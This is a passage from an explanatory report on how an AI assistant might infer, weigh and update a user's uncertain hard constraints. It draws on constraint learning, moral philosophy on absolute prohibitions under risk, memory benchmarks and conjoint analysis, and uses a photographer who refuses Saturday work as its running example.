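where σ measures the typical spread of the known and learned rewards. A penalty equal to σ gives a probability of 0.5, and one of 3σ gives 0.88. These numbers are not posterior probabilities like the photographer's 0.78. A feature with no penalty still gets a probability of 0.27, and the formula takes no direct account of the number of demonstrations. The numbers are better for ranking suspected constraints than for calculating the risk of breaking one.

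Glazier and colleagues tested the method on 9-by-9 grids. The agent lost 4 points for each move, or about 5.7 for a diagonal one, and 50 for breaking a constraint. It earned 10 for reaching the goal. The constraints covered particular squares, directions of movement and colours. In most tests, a random move replaced the chosen one 10% of the time.

They also ran a simpler test with hard constraints and no random moves, counting anything with a probability of at least 0.6 as a constraint. The method did better than Scobee and Sastry's with few demonstrations and about as well with more. On random grids with soft constraints, both missed and false constraints became much less common with more demonstrations. At the best setting for judging errors, the method almost never added a constraint that didn't exist.

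To decide how much the learned constraints should count, Glazier and colleagues next calculated one policy that ignores them and another that includes their penalties, then compared three ways of combining the two policies.

| Method | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest value under either policy |
| Weighted average | Averages the two policies' probabilities for each action, then picks an action at random using the result |
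| Model of deliberation | Switches attention at random between the goal and the constraints, adding up the case for each action as it goes |

The greedy method is flawed because a penalty can only lower an action's value, so the highest value always comes from the policy that ignores the constraints. The photographer's assistant would take the wedding however large the penalty. With a weighted average, the assistant would take it some of the time, which brings back the problem with randomising.

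The third method uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people choose. At each moment, the decision-maker compares the options on a single attribute and adds the result to a running preference for each option. Similar options also weaken each other. The model can reproduce the compromise effect, in which people favour an intermediate option over two extremes.

Glazier and colleagues prove that a weighted average of a goal-seeking policy and a constrained policy sometimes can't make a given action more likely than all the others. Suppose the goal-seeking policy chooses three actions with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy chooses them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average gives the second action a probability of exactly 1/3. The other two share the remaining 2/3, so at least one of them is at least as likely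 as the second.

The main comparison used 100 random grids with 200 demonstrations each and varied the weight on the constraints from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The agent that used the model of deliberation took shorter routes, incurred lower penalties and broke fewer constraints than the one that used a weighted average. Its behaviour was also closer to the demonstrations, especially when the constraints had a high weight.

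Part of this advantage may come from less randomness. When all the weight is on one policy, the weighted average still picks actions at random from that policy's probabilities, while the model of deliberation always takes the best action. The demonstrations also came from a computer's optimal policy, not from people, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent makes trade-offs as humans do. And an assistant shouldn't always copy a person's tendency to compromise. If the photographer has a hard rule, the assistant shouldn't take the Friday job just because it falls between two extremes.

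## Can a rule be absolute when its breach is only probable?

A finite penalty lets a large enough fee justify a breach, while an infinite one rules out every option with any chance of a breach. Moral philosophers face a similar choice over absolute prohibitions, such as Kant's view that people must keep their promises whatever the consequences. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, and Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argue that such prohibitions can't give sensible guidance to someone who is unsure whether an act would break them:

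1. An absolute prohibition must apply to an act either at any probability of a breach, only when a breach is certain, or only above some threshold probability.
2. If it applies at any probability, it forbids nearly everything.
3. If it applies only at certainty, it forbids almost nothing.
4. If it applies above a threshold, two acts can each be permissible although doing both is not.
5. So there is no acceptable answer.

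On the photographer's menu, each answer leads to a different choice. If any risk of a breach rules out a job, the assistant takes no job. If only a sure breach rules out a job, it takes the Saturday wedding, because there is a 22% chance that the photographer has no rule. With a threshold of 0.05 on the probability of a breach, it takes the Friday job.

### Any risk, or only certainty

Huemer supports step 2 with the example of promises. Almost any action has a tiny chance of breaking a promise that the person has forgotten, so a ban on any such risk would forbid almost everything. The photographer's assistant can avoid all risk by declining work, but only because the example has a single rule. If the photographer might also have a rule against turning down regular clients, declining is risky too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds that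 demanding that people do nothing would be excessive even if doing nothing were perfectly safe. It is permissible to drive a friend to the airport despite the small risk of killing a pedestrian.

One reply to step 2 is that absolute prohibitions concern only what people intend, which they can know much better than what will happen. A pilot who bombs a military target may foresee civilian deaths without intending them. The photographer's rule might likewise be against *agreeing* to work on a Saturday, in which case a Friday job that ran late would not break it. But Huemer points out that people can also be uncertain about what they intend, as when they mean to harm someone who is only probably innocent. Similarly, accepting the wedding certainly means agreeing to Saturday work, but there is only a 78% chance that the photographer has a rule against that. Limiting the rule to intentions therefore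 removes only the uncertainty about Friday's schedule. It would also let the assistant accept a Friday party that nearly always lasts until 2 a.m., which the photographer probably would not want.

Step 3 is especially hard to deny when the rule is inferred. Under the assumptions that gave 0.78, even 100 refusals would raise the posterior only to 0.99994, so an assistant that waited for certainty would never enforce the rule.

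### Two skiers and a million trials

Most of the debate is about thresholds. In Jackson and Smith's example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who endangers it. The example assumes that killing a deliberate attacker is right, but that killing an innocent skier, who endangers others by accident, is absolutely forbidden. Each skier has the same independent probability p of being innocent. Suppose p is 4% and shooting is permissible only if the probability of killing an innocent person is below a threshold of 5%. It is then permissible to shoot either skier, but wrong to shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 2p − p², or 7.84%.

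A defender could judge each shot separately and allow both, but killing both skiers with one bullet would still be forbidden, because that single act would exceed the threshold. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets affects whether the killings are permissible.

Another reply is to limit the total risk of the whole series of acts. Huemer objects that this would forbid almost any criminal justice system. Suppose that the threshold is again 5% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in 20,000. A million convictions close to this limit would still punish about 50 innocent people, so the risk of punishing at least one is far above 5%. Limiting each person's total risk instead doesn't help much, because a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger evidence in the next trial than a juror serving for the first time.

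### Twenty Friday jobs

The photographer's Friday jobs raise a similar problem. Each job has a 3.9% chance of a violation, which is below the 5% threshold, but two together have a 7.6% chance of at least one. If the threshold applies to each decision, the assistant would accept the two jobs separately but reject a single contract for both.

For n jobs, the chance of at least one breach is

0.78 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

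The table compares this with the result of wrongly treating the violation probabilities as independent, which is 1 − 0.961ⁿ.

| Friday jobs | Expected breaches | Chance of at least one breach | Chance if the risks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.195 | 17.6% | 18.0% |
| 20 | 0.78 | 50% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 77.5% | 98% |

The independent calculation is wrong because it treats each job as if it were for a new photographer who might or might not have the rule, when every job is for the same one. If the rule doesn't exist, no number of late finishes can break it, so the chance of a breach cannot exceed 78%. The skiers are different, because we learn nothing about one from finding out that the other is innocent.

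This also makes asking the photographer more valuable when many jobs depend on the answer. The chance of at least one breach in twenty jobs would rise to 64% if the photographer confirmed the rule and fall to zero if they denied it.

### A limit for each decision or a budget for the year

An assistant that applied a threshold of 0.05 to each job would accept all twenty. With a budget of 0.05 expected breaches for the whole period, it could accept only one of them, and the remaining 0.011 would cover 14 weekday jobs. Two jobs use the same amount of the budget whether they are under one contract or two, because the expected number of breaches is the same.

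A budget can make the assistant treat identical jobs differently, accepting a Friday job in March but declining the same job in October because the budget has been used up. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, finds this implausible in ethics, where one person could be forbidden to take a risk that another may take, only because the first had used more of a lifetime "moral risk budget". The objection seems weaker for a personal assistant, because someone who has already risked one free Saturday this year may well be reluctant to risk another. Unlike Huemer's courts, the photographer can also keep within a budget without giving up the whole activity, since most weekday work would still fit.

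Deciding how long the budget should last is harder. If it were renewed every month and the assistant accepted one Friday job each time, the chance of at least one breach over a year would be 36%. This is the original problem with months in place of jobs. A budget for the photographer's whole career would allow only one Friday job ever. The assistant can't work out the right period from the probabilities, but the photographer could say how much risk to Saturdays is tolerable in a year.

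### A separate limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend thresholds by applying them separately to each person whose rights are at stake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is then permissible to shoot both skiers, however many bullets are used, because neither faces too high a risk of being wrongly killed. Criminal trials are also acceptable if each defendant's risk of wrongful punishment is low enough.

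But this reply fails when several risks fall on one person. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, describes a patient with three conditions, each of which needs a drug that might harm her. The risk from each drug can be below the threshold while the combined risk is above it. Huemer accepts that such cases are less common than risks spread across many people. But they are the usual case for a personal assistant, because all twenty Friday jobs affect the same photographer.

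Huemer also shows that applying a probability limit to each person separately can permit a much worse act than the one it forbids. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier has two ways to end a war, either of which would save many more lives than it took. One is to shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. The other is to fire a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The limit forbids the shot but permits the missile, because each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of being killed.

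Giving each *Saturday* its own limit would cause the same problem. Suppose a client wants the photographer for one of the next twenty Saturdays, to be drawn by lot. The probability of breaking the rule on each Saturday is 0.039, so all of them pass a threshold of 0.05. But the contract guarantees that the photographer will work one Saturday, and it is as likely to break the rule as the wedding is.

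### A threshold from stochastic dominance

Critics also complain that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive one from the principle, which almost everyone accepts, that it is irrational to choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads.

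In Tarsney's main example, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5, while keeping a promise is infinitely good and breaking one is infinitely bad. If p is the probability that they promised, painting has a probability p of being worth at least 20, and the game has a probability 1 − p. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each of the other possible values, and more likely to reach some. Painting therefore dominates the game once p reaches a threshold of 0.5. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the game will be a disappointment, the threshold falls to 0.4.

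If the photographer's rule works like the promise, declining the wedding dominates accepting it once the rule's posterior probability reaches 0.5, which happens at the ninth refusal. Dominance therefore excludes the wedding at a probability of 0.78 but still permits the Friday job.

The result depends on treating a kept promise as infinitely good and a broken one as infinitely bad. The first assumption is doubtful for a prohibition, since declining a wedding merely avoids a breach. If keeping the rule adds no value, only the wedding has any chance of being worth 100 points, so declining dominates it only if a breach is certain. Tarsney notes that enough uncertainty about the options' other value can make the first assumption unnecessary and push the threshold close to zero, but the threshold then depends on the amount of uncertainty.

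He also accepts that a limit of 0.5 is far too lax for serious prohibitions. A judge should not punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Dominance therefore gives an upper limit on the acceptable risk, and a stricter limit needs a different justification.

To solve the adding-up problem, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately, so a series of permissible choices is itself permissible. He counts shooting both skiers with one bullet as two choices if the marksman could have shot either one alone. If the marksman can only shoot both or neither, shooting is a single choice and is wrong. Similarly, the assistant would accept two Friday jobs in one contract if it could decline either, but reject the contract if the client insisted on both. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse.

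His argument for this starts with a person who may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, it seems that a thousand people may each take such a risk, or that one person may do so a thousand times. That person could then take all the risks at once by pressing one button. In the final steps, the separate risks become a certainty that exactly ten innocent people will die, and then their names are revealed. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, although each seems to make little moral difference. Setting a budget means rejecting the step from a thousand people taking one risk each to one person taking them all. This is easier to justify for the photographer because the risks threaten the same person's Saturdays.

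### Ignoring remote possibilities

Lee-Stronach tries to keep strict priorities without letting tiny risks decide everything. In his example, an official who gives pedestrians' safety priority over passengers' satisfaction must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Raising the limit has a 0.1% chance of a safety cost of 1,000, while keeping it has a 45% chance of a safety cost of 2. The expected safety costs are 1 and 0.9 respectively, so a lexicographic rule keeps the current limit because of a very unlikely outcome.

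His solution is to ignore any possibility that is too improbable compared with the most likely one. With an odds threshold of 1 to 99, the official ignores the 0.1% chance and raises the limit. The photographer's assistant would also ignore the chance that the weekday job moves to Saturday, but not the chance of a late finish on Friday, which has odds of 1 to 19. It would therefore take the weekday job, which is more sensible than taking no work.

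The problem returns with many jobs. Eleven weekday jobs have about a 1.1% chance that at least one moves to Saturday, which is too likely to ignore. But if the assistant considers each job separately, the chance that it moves is small enough to ignore. Lee-Stronach argues that the underlying moral theory should determine how the possibilities are described, and that settling this removes the contradiction. For a rule against *any* Saturday work, the relevant possibility is presumably that at least one job moves. An assistant that kept ignoring the risks one at a time could accept a thousand weekday jobs despite a 49% chance of at least one breach.

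Lee-Stronach thinks the right threshold depends on the situation. He recommends whichever threshold would best serve the person's moral priorities if they followed it as a rule, given the stakes, the quality of the information and the limits on their time and ability. Limited time and ability are a weak reason for software to use a threshold, since it can multiply small probabilities almost instantly. Poor information is a better reason, since an assistant may not know whether the weekday risk is 0.1% or 0.01%.

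Lee-Stronach's later argument in *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that a rule which judges each act only by its own risk can't meet all of several modest requirements. These include permitting some risky acts, forbidding some acts that are not certain breaches, and treating morally equivalent acts alike. Rules that compare the available options, including lexicographic rules, can meet them all. But the requirement to permit some risky acts is weak, because a lexicographic assistant meets it by taking the least risky job when every option is risky, even if it would turn down the weekday job whenever taking no job was an option. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that under this rule any chance of doing right, however small, outweighs any amount of good.

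### Finite weights and capped benefits

Huemer's solution is to give up absolute rules. If a breach that is certain to happen has a finite weight W, a breach with probability p has a weight of p × W. The photographer's penalty weight M works the same way. It judges one job and twenty jobs consistently, because utilities and expected penalties both sum across jobs. With M at 1,000, each Friday job is worth a net 60 − 39 = 21 points, and twenty are worth 420. But a valuable enough Saturday job would still justify a breach.

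A cap on benefits can make the rule absolute again. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives adds at most 100 points, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Saving lives can therefore never justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough of them can justify up to a 10% risk of killing someone innocent.

Suppose all the photographer's work in a season can add at most 100 points, and the penalty for a breach is still 1,000. Once the photographer confirmed the rule, no fee would justify a Saturday wedding. The assistant could still accept one Friday job worth 60 points with an expected penalty of 50. A second Friday job could add at most 40 points, which is less than its expected penalty, so the assistant would decline it even without a separate risk budget.

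Capping the total benefit may be the most promising way to reconcile an absolute rule with small risks, but the cap has to reflect what the photographer values. Extra income often matters less to a person who already has plenty, but it is odd to count a third life saved for less because someone has already saved two. The assistant also becomes extremely cautious near the cap, which would make no sense to a photographer who still wanted more work. If only half a point of possible benefit remained, it would refuse even the weekday job, which has an expected penalty of one point.

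### The answers built into the architectures

The table shows how many of twenty Friday jobs each design would accept if the only alternative to each job were no work. It assumes that the assistant doesn't randomise and that the posterior stays at 0.78.

| Design | Answer to the question of risk | Friday jobs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, no slack | Any risk is too much | 0 |
| Lexicographic, slack of 0.05 per job | Threshold for each decision | 20 |
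| CMDP, budget of 0.05 for the period | Threshold for the total | 1 |
| Shield, violation limit of 0.05 per job | Threshold for each decision | 20 |
| Shield that turns on at a posterior of 0.8 | Threshold for the rule's existence | 20 |
| Infinite penalty | Any risk is too much | 0 |
| Penalty of 1,000 points | The rule has a finite weight | 20 |

The numbers depend on the settings as well as the architecture. A CMDP with a budget of zero would accept no Friday jobs, and neither would an assistant with a finite penalty above about 1,538 points. None of these designs applies a rule only when the rule is certain. A shield would do so if its designer set the switch at a posterior of 1, but then it would never turn on for an inferred rule.

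## Exceptions, context and change over time

So far, the photographer has refused every Saturday job. Suppose a cousin now offers the usual fee for photographing a party on a Saturday, and the photographer accepts. Four explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What is true of the photographer | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Still has the rule, but broke it by mistake, perhaps without checking the date | Regrets it or tries to move the party, and refuses later Saturday jobs from anyone |
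| A built-in exception | Has a rule that never covered family | Has no regrets, accepts other family jobs and refuses strangers |
| An abandoned rule | Had the rule until recently | Accepts Saturday jobs from strangers too, perhaps after a change such as a new mortgage |
| No rule | Dislikes Saturday work, but found this offer good enough | Accepts good Saturday offers about as rarely as before |

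If the photographer's departure from the rule was a slip or a built-in exception, the rule still forbids the Saturday wedding among the current options. If the photographer has abandoned the rule or never had one, the assistant should take the wedding. If the rule never existed, the assistant should also doubt the other rules it inferred in the same way.

### What one accepted job does to the probability

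If a hard rule allows no slips, this one acceptance takes its probability from 0.78 to zero.

People do make mistakes, so suppose that a photographer with the rule accepts 2% of Saturday offers by accident. Such a person has only a 67% chance of refusing twenty offers in a row, so the refusals are weaker evidence for the rule than before. Even before the cousin calls, its probability is

0.3 × 0.98²⁰ / (0.3 × 0.98²⁰ + 0.7 × 0.9²⁰) = 0.200 / 0.285 = 0.70

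instead of 0.78. The acceptance has a 2% chance under the rule and a 10% chance under dislike alone, so the probability of the rule becomes

0.70 × 0.02 / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.32

The assistant has to guess the slip rate, and the guess matters.

| Slip rate | Probability of the rule after 20 refusals | After one acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 2% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
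| 5% | 0.56 | 0.39 |

A higher slip rate makes one acceptance weaker evidence against the rule, but it also makes refusals less informative. At 10%, a photographer with the rule would behave exactly like one without it, and the probability of the rule would stay at 0.30 whatever the photographer accepted or refused.

The fall from 0.70 to 0.32 switches the assistant from the Friday job to the wedding under a penalty of 100 points, but it still takes the Friday job if the violation probability is limited to 0.05.

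### "No Saturdays except for family"

That calculation leaves out the possibility that the rule has an exception. Suppose the assistant gives "no Saturdays except for family" a prior probability of 0.05 and reduces the prior for the plain rule to 0.25. A photographer whose rule has this exception would accept half of the Saturday offers from family. None of the twenty refused offers came from family.

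| Hypothesis | Prior | After 20 refusals | After one accepted family job | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Saturdays | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| No Saturdays except for family | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Dislike only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

A single case makes the rule with the exception five times as likely as the plain rule. The wedding is for strangers, so both versions forbid it, and the assistant's probability that the photographer has a rule against it returns to 0.70, its value before the cousin called. A second family job raises that probability to 0.91.

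This result depends on one or two cases and on the doubtful assumption that someone who merely dislikes Saturday work would be no keener to work for a cousin than for a stranger. If that person would also accept half of the family's offers, the probability of a rule against the wedding would be 0.32 after one family job and 0.28 after two. The assistant could test the assumption against weekday jobs. A photographer who accepts weekday jobs from relatives at fees they would refuse from strangers may simply like working for family.

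Exceptions are also far too easy to add. The party might have been the only Saturday offer in June, or the only one within walking distance, so "except in June" or "except within walking distance" would fit just as well. If ten exceptions fit equally well and split the prior of 0.05 between them, each ends up with a probability of only about 0.06. If the assistant could invent a new exception after every acceptance, no behaviour would count against the rule. An exception should therefore start with a lower prior than the plain rule, and the assistant should trust it only after it has predicted new cases.

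### Representing context

The simplest way to store an exception is to make the constraint depend on the circumstances. In an MDP, the constraint cost can be 1 for paid Saturday work for a stranger and 0 for the same work for a relative. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the example of merging onto a motorway, where cars can be closer together in slow, heavy traffic but need more space in bad weather.

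This works only if the state records the relevant feature. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) trains a network to judge which actions are acceptable in a small simulated world where people ask for water. The network classifies each situation and action into one of 27 types, and a veto blocks unacceptable actions. The judgements carry over to new people as long as the types capture everything relevant. Balogh also constructs worlds, such as one with a limited stock of water, where a single type can cover cases that need different decisions. Similarly, if the photographer's booking form doesn't record whether the client is a relative, the assistant has to treat cousins and strangers alike.

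The order of priorities can also depend on the state. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) assigns each state to a context with its own lexicographic order. In its example, a car puts travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in a busy city, and avoiding uneven surfaces first in a construction zone. The contexts are ranked too, so if a street is both urban and under construction, the order from the higher-ranked context applies. The photographer could put free Saturdays above helping clients in general, but below helping family.

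Switching between priority orders can trap an assistant in a loop. For example, its weekday order might put income first, so it moves an undated shoot to the next free day, a Saturday. Its Saturday order puts free time first, so it removes the date again. Rustagi and colleagues' algorithm looks for states from which the plan can never reach its goal. It then recalculates the plans for lower-ranked contexts while keeping the actions in higher-ranked ones fixed. The method can infer which context each state belongs to from a few expert demonstrations, but it must be given the order of priorities in each context.

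An assistant can also keep the original rule and add a norm that overrides it. "Help family when they ask" might override "no work on Saturdays", and "never miss a child's birthday" might override both. The Saturday rule then doesn't need rewriting for each exception, but someone has to decide which norm takes priority whenever two conflict.

Other norms can defeat a norm without making it a weighted trade-off. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) quotes the philosopher Fried, who accepts that killing one innocent person might be right if it saved a whole nation. Fried denies that this makes right and wrong always a matter of degree, because he thinks the usual categories no longer apply in a catastrophe. Similarly, the photographer could make an exception for family and still refuse to work for a stranger at any fee.

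The way a choice is presented can also create an apparent exception. Bartels asked people about decisions to harm a resource to prevent greater harm to it. When they judged such a decision on its own, those who endorsed rules against harm approved of it less. When they compared it with letting the greater harm happen, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether someone caused or allowed it. A photographer might refuse Saturday jobs that arrive one at a time but accept one from a list, so an assistant that starts presenting offers as a list could mistake the effect of its own presentation for an exception.

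### Rules that change

If the photographer may have given up the rule, the assistant can look for a change point, a moment when the behaviour changed. Suppose the photographer has a 1% chance of giving up the rule before each new offer, and accepts half of all Saturday jobs after giving it up. The slip rate is 2%, and someone who never had the rule accepts 10%. The table leaves out the family exception and starts from the same twenty refusals.

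| Explanation | After one acceptance | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is still in force | 0.24 | Less than 0.01 |
| The photographer has given it up | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| The rule never existed | 0.63 | 0.16 |

One acceptance is weak evidence that the person's rule has changed, because people seldom give up such rules. Three in a row would be very unlikely without a change in the rule. But a sudden rise in fees could also explain them, so the assistant has to consider how good the offers were.

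A cruder approach is to discount old evidence. Suppose the weight of each refusal halves every six months. The table shows the highest probability the rule can reach if the photographer refuses every Saturday offer forever.

| Saturday offers | Highest probability of the rule |
|---|---|
| One a week | 0.92 |
| One a month | 0.48 |
| One a year | 0.32 |

With one offer a year, the probability hardly rises above the prior of 0.30, even if the photographer has kept the rule for decades. Discounting treats a lack of recent evidence as evidence of change. This is a particular problem for hard rules, because clients stop making offers they know the photographer will refuse. Estimating how often people abandon such rules would be better. If 5% did so each year, a year without offers would reduce the probability only from 0.70 to about 0.67.

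*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) reduces confidence in different kinds of memory at different rates. Without confirmation, confidence halves in about 69 days for a stable value, a week for a preference tied to one context, and a day and a half for a passing goal. Even at the slowest rate, confidence in a rule that went untested for a year would fall to less than 3% of its original level, before an adjustment that the system learns.

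*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that forgets selectively instead. The system predicts how much a user will like each of several AI-written responses. When a prediction is worse than usual for that user, the system lowers its confidence in its estimates for the features involved and leaves the rest alone. For example, someone who starts to prefer longer answers may not have changed their mind about formality. In tests on ratings from 1,500 people, with simulated changes in preference, the system scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount everything.

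With selective forgetting, a rule doesn't fade just because nobody tests it. But the system learns only from the option it chooses, so an assistant that declines every Saturday job would miss a change in the rule, as with the mistaken shield. Researchers' tests can miss changes in a similar way, because a changed preference can't affect what the assistant does if the topic never comes up again. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) therefore requires at least three later sessions on the topic of each changed preference.

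### How well assistants handle context and change

Assistants often apply what they remember where it doesn't belong. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) introduces a benchmark that sorts remembered preferences into those an assistant should ignore, those that should support its answer and those that should dominate it. For example, an assistant should ignore a taste for music with a strong rhythm when the user asks for something to fall asleep to. The test set contains 953 hand-checked pairs of a preference and a request. The table shows how often humans and models chose the right category.

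| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 38% |

When given several preferences at once, humans classified all of them correctly 73% of the time, while the models did so 2% to 6% of the time. Newer models may do better. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the four, did worst. These results still suggest that an assistant with a correct note about Saturdays might apply it to the wrong requests.

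Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested assistants' memory for how users want them to behave, such as whether to ask before acting. Four simulated users had 99 sessions each over four months, and five preferences per user changed along the way. The best memory system, which kept notes in a file, chose correctly both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for assistants with no memory. But when a user wanted different things at work and at home, it got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without memory. The notes preserved the preference but often lost the context. When the researchers supplied the right preference directly, both scores were above 98%, so the main difficulty was learning and recalling preferences.

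Hossain and colleagues' system chooses whether to keep a belief, add one, narrow one to a context, revise one, hold a new claim until something confirms it, or ask the user. When a simulated user wanted something different in a new context, it narrowed the belief 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a system that replaced old beliefs with new ones. These actions correspond well to the four explanations, since a system should keep the rule after a slip, narrow it for an exception, and revise it when the user has abandoned it.

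*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 cases of sustained interest in a category, taken from records of real online activity, and found that 77% were reinforced over time. In its test of whether models notice that a preference has expired, the best system scored 79.9% but relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time. An interest in a category is much weaker than a hard rule, so these figures don't show how long hard rules last.

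People may also work out their constraints only when a case comes up. For their September 2026 study of travel planning, Sun and colleagues interviewed travellers for 90 minutes each and had them try planning trips with Gemini and Tripadvisor. They identified 11 things people do with constraints and preferences, such as discovering and refining them. One mother knew only that she wanted child-friendly restaurants until a review complaining about noise led her to rule one out. Another traveller saw a picture of red maple leaves and began planning around them. She worried that a tool which fixed her interests at the start would make her "start all over again". The criticisms of the tools may be out of date, since the interviews took place in 2024. But the photographer might likewise have had no view about family jobs until the cousin called, in which case no earlier evidence could have revealed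 the exception.

Asking about a lasting constraint can be worthwhile even when the current task alone doesn't justify the interruption. In October 2026, *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* tested this on 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the answer would be useful more than once. A method that considered only the current task asked about 5.1% of these, while one that counted future uses asked about 80.3%.

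The calculation counts future uses at full value, although the paper acknowledges that answers can go out of date. In its example, asking a question loses 0.15 and each use of the answer gains 0.05, so four uses make asking worthwhile. If the answer had a 20% chance of going out of date between uses, and was worth nothing after that, four uses would gain only 0.148 on average, slightly less than asking loses.

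### How each architecture takes in an exception

All four architectures can accommodate a known exception for family, but they go wrong in different ways if nobody adds it.

| Architecture | How to add the exception | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | Stop counting family jobs as breaches, or rank family above Saturdays | The assistant prefers no job to any family job |
| CMDP | Set the cost of family jobs to zero | Family jobs don't fit the budget, or use up what was meant for accidental breaches |
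| Shield | Add family jobs to the allowed actions | The shield blocks every family job |
| Large penalty | Remove the penalty for family jobs | Accepting a family job can lower the inferred penalty for everyone |

The problem with the penalty arises when the assistant infers M from behaviour. Suppose the cousin's party was worth 30 points and the only alternative was no job. If the assistant assumes that the same penalty applies to all clients, it will infer from the photographer's acceptance that M is below 30. The strangers' wedding would then be worth at least 70 points after the penalty, more than the Friday job, so the assistant would take it and break the photographer's rule against working for strangers.

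When the exception is only probable, the architectures differ in how soon they act on it. Suppose another relative offers a Saturday job worth 50 points and the alternative is no job. Only the plain rule forbids this job, so the probability that accepting it would be a violation is 0.12 after one accepted family job and 0.007 after two. A lexicographic assistant with no slack would decline in both cases. A CMDP that can't randomise and a shield, each with a limit of 0.05, would decline after one accepted job and accept after two. An assistant with a penalty of 1,000 points would do the same. With a penalty of 100, it would accept in both cases.

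If a neural network makes the decisions, retraining it to accept family jobs could also make it more willing to work for strangers. Balogh's method accepts further training only if the network still reproduces every judgement on a required list by a set margin. In a second simulated world, where the network had to avoid saying harmful words, protected networks completed all 270 test episodes without saying one. The photographer's assistant could use a similar check to reject any update that made it accept a stranger's wedding. But if the photographer later gave up the rule, the check would block that change too until someone removed the rule from the list.

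## When stated rules and behaviour disagree

So far, the assistant has had only the photographer's refusals as evidence. If it also considers what the photographer says, words and behaviour can disagree in two ways. The photographer may say "I never work Saturdays" after accepting five of the last twenty Saturday jobs, or may have refused all twenty without ever mentioning a rule.

A rule that someone keeps but never states is easier to handle than one they state but break. People seldom list their rules unprompted, so silence is evidence against a rule only if there was an occasion to mention it. When someone breaks a rule they have stated, the assistant has the harder task of deciding whether they overstated what they want or failed to act on it.

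### "Completely unacceptable" products

Market researchers have faced this problem for decades. In conjoint analysis, people judge whole products, and the researcher works out how much each feature contributes to those judgements. Some versions first ask which features are "completely unacceptable" and then drop every product that has one, which treats the answer as a hard constraint.

*Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (Green and Srinivasan, 1990) describes two studies, by Klein (1986) and by Green, Krieger and Bansal (1988), in which a significant fraction of respondents did not reject every product with a feature they had called unacceptable. They treated the feature as a serious drawback that other features could make up for. But the researchers predicted people's first choices about equally well whether they took "unacceptable" to mean certain rejection or the lowest score for that feature.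 This may be because a product with a serious drawback rarely comes first under either assumption.

Mehta, Moore and Pavia (1992), in *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, gave features that people had labelled unacceptable a low but finite utility instead of eliminating the products that had them. They tried this with two interview methods. In the one where a computer asks people to compare pairs of products, the finite utility predicted better than elimination. It predicted no better than a model that ignored the labels, but it needed about 30% fewer comparisons.

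The company that makes the interview software came to a similar view. Orme and Johnson (1996), in *Staying out of Trouble with ACA*, write that respondents are "too willing to discard levels" and advise researchers to avoid the question. Those who ask it anyway should set the size of the loss by testing it on extra choices.

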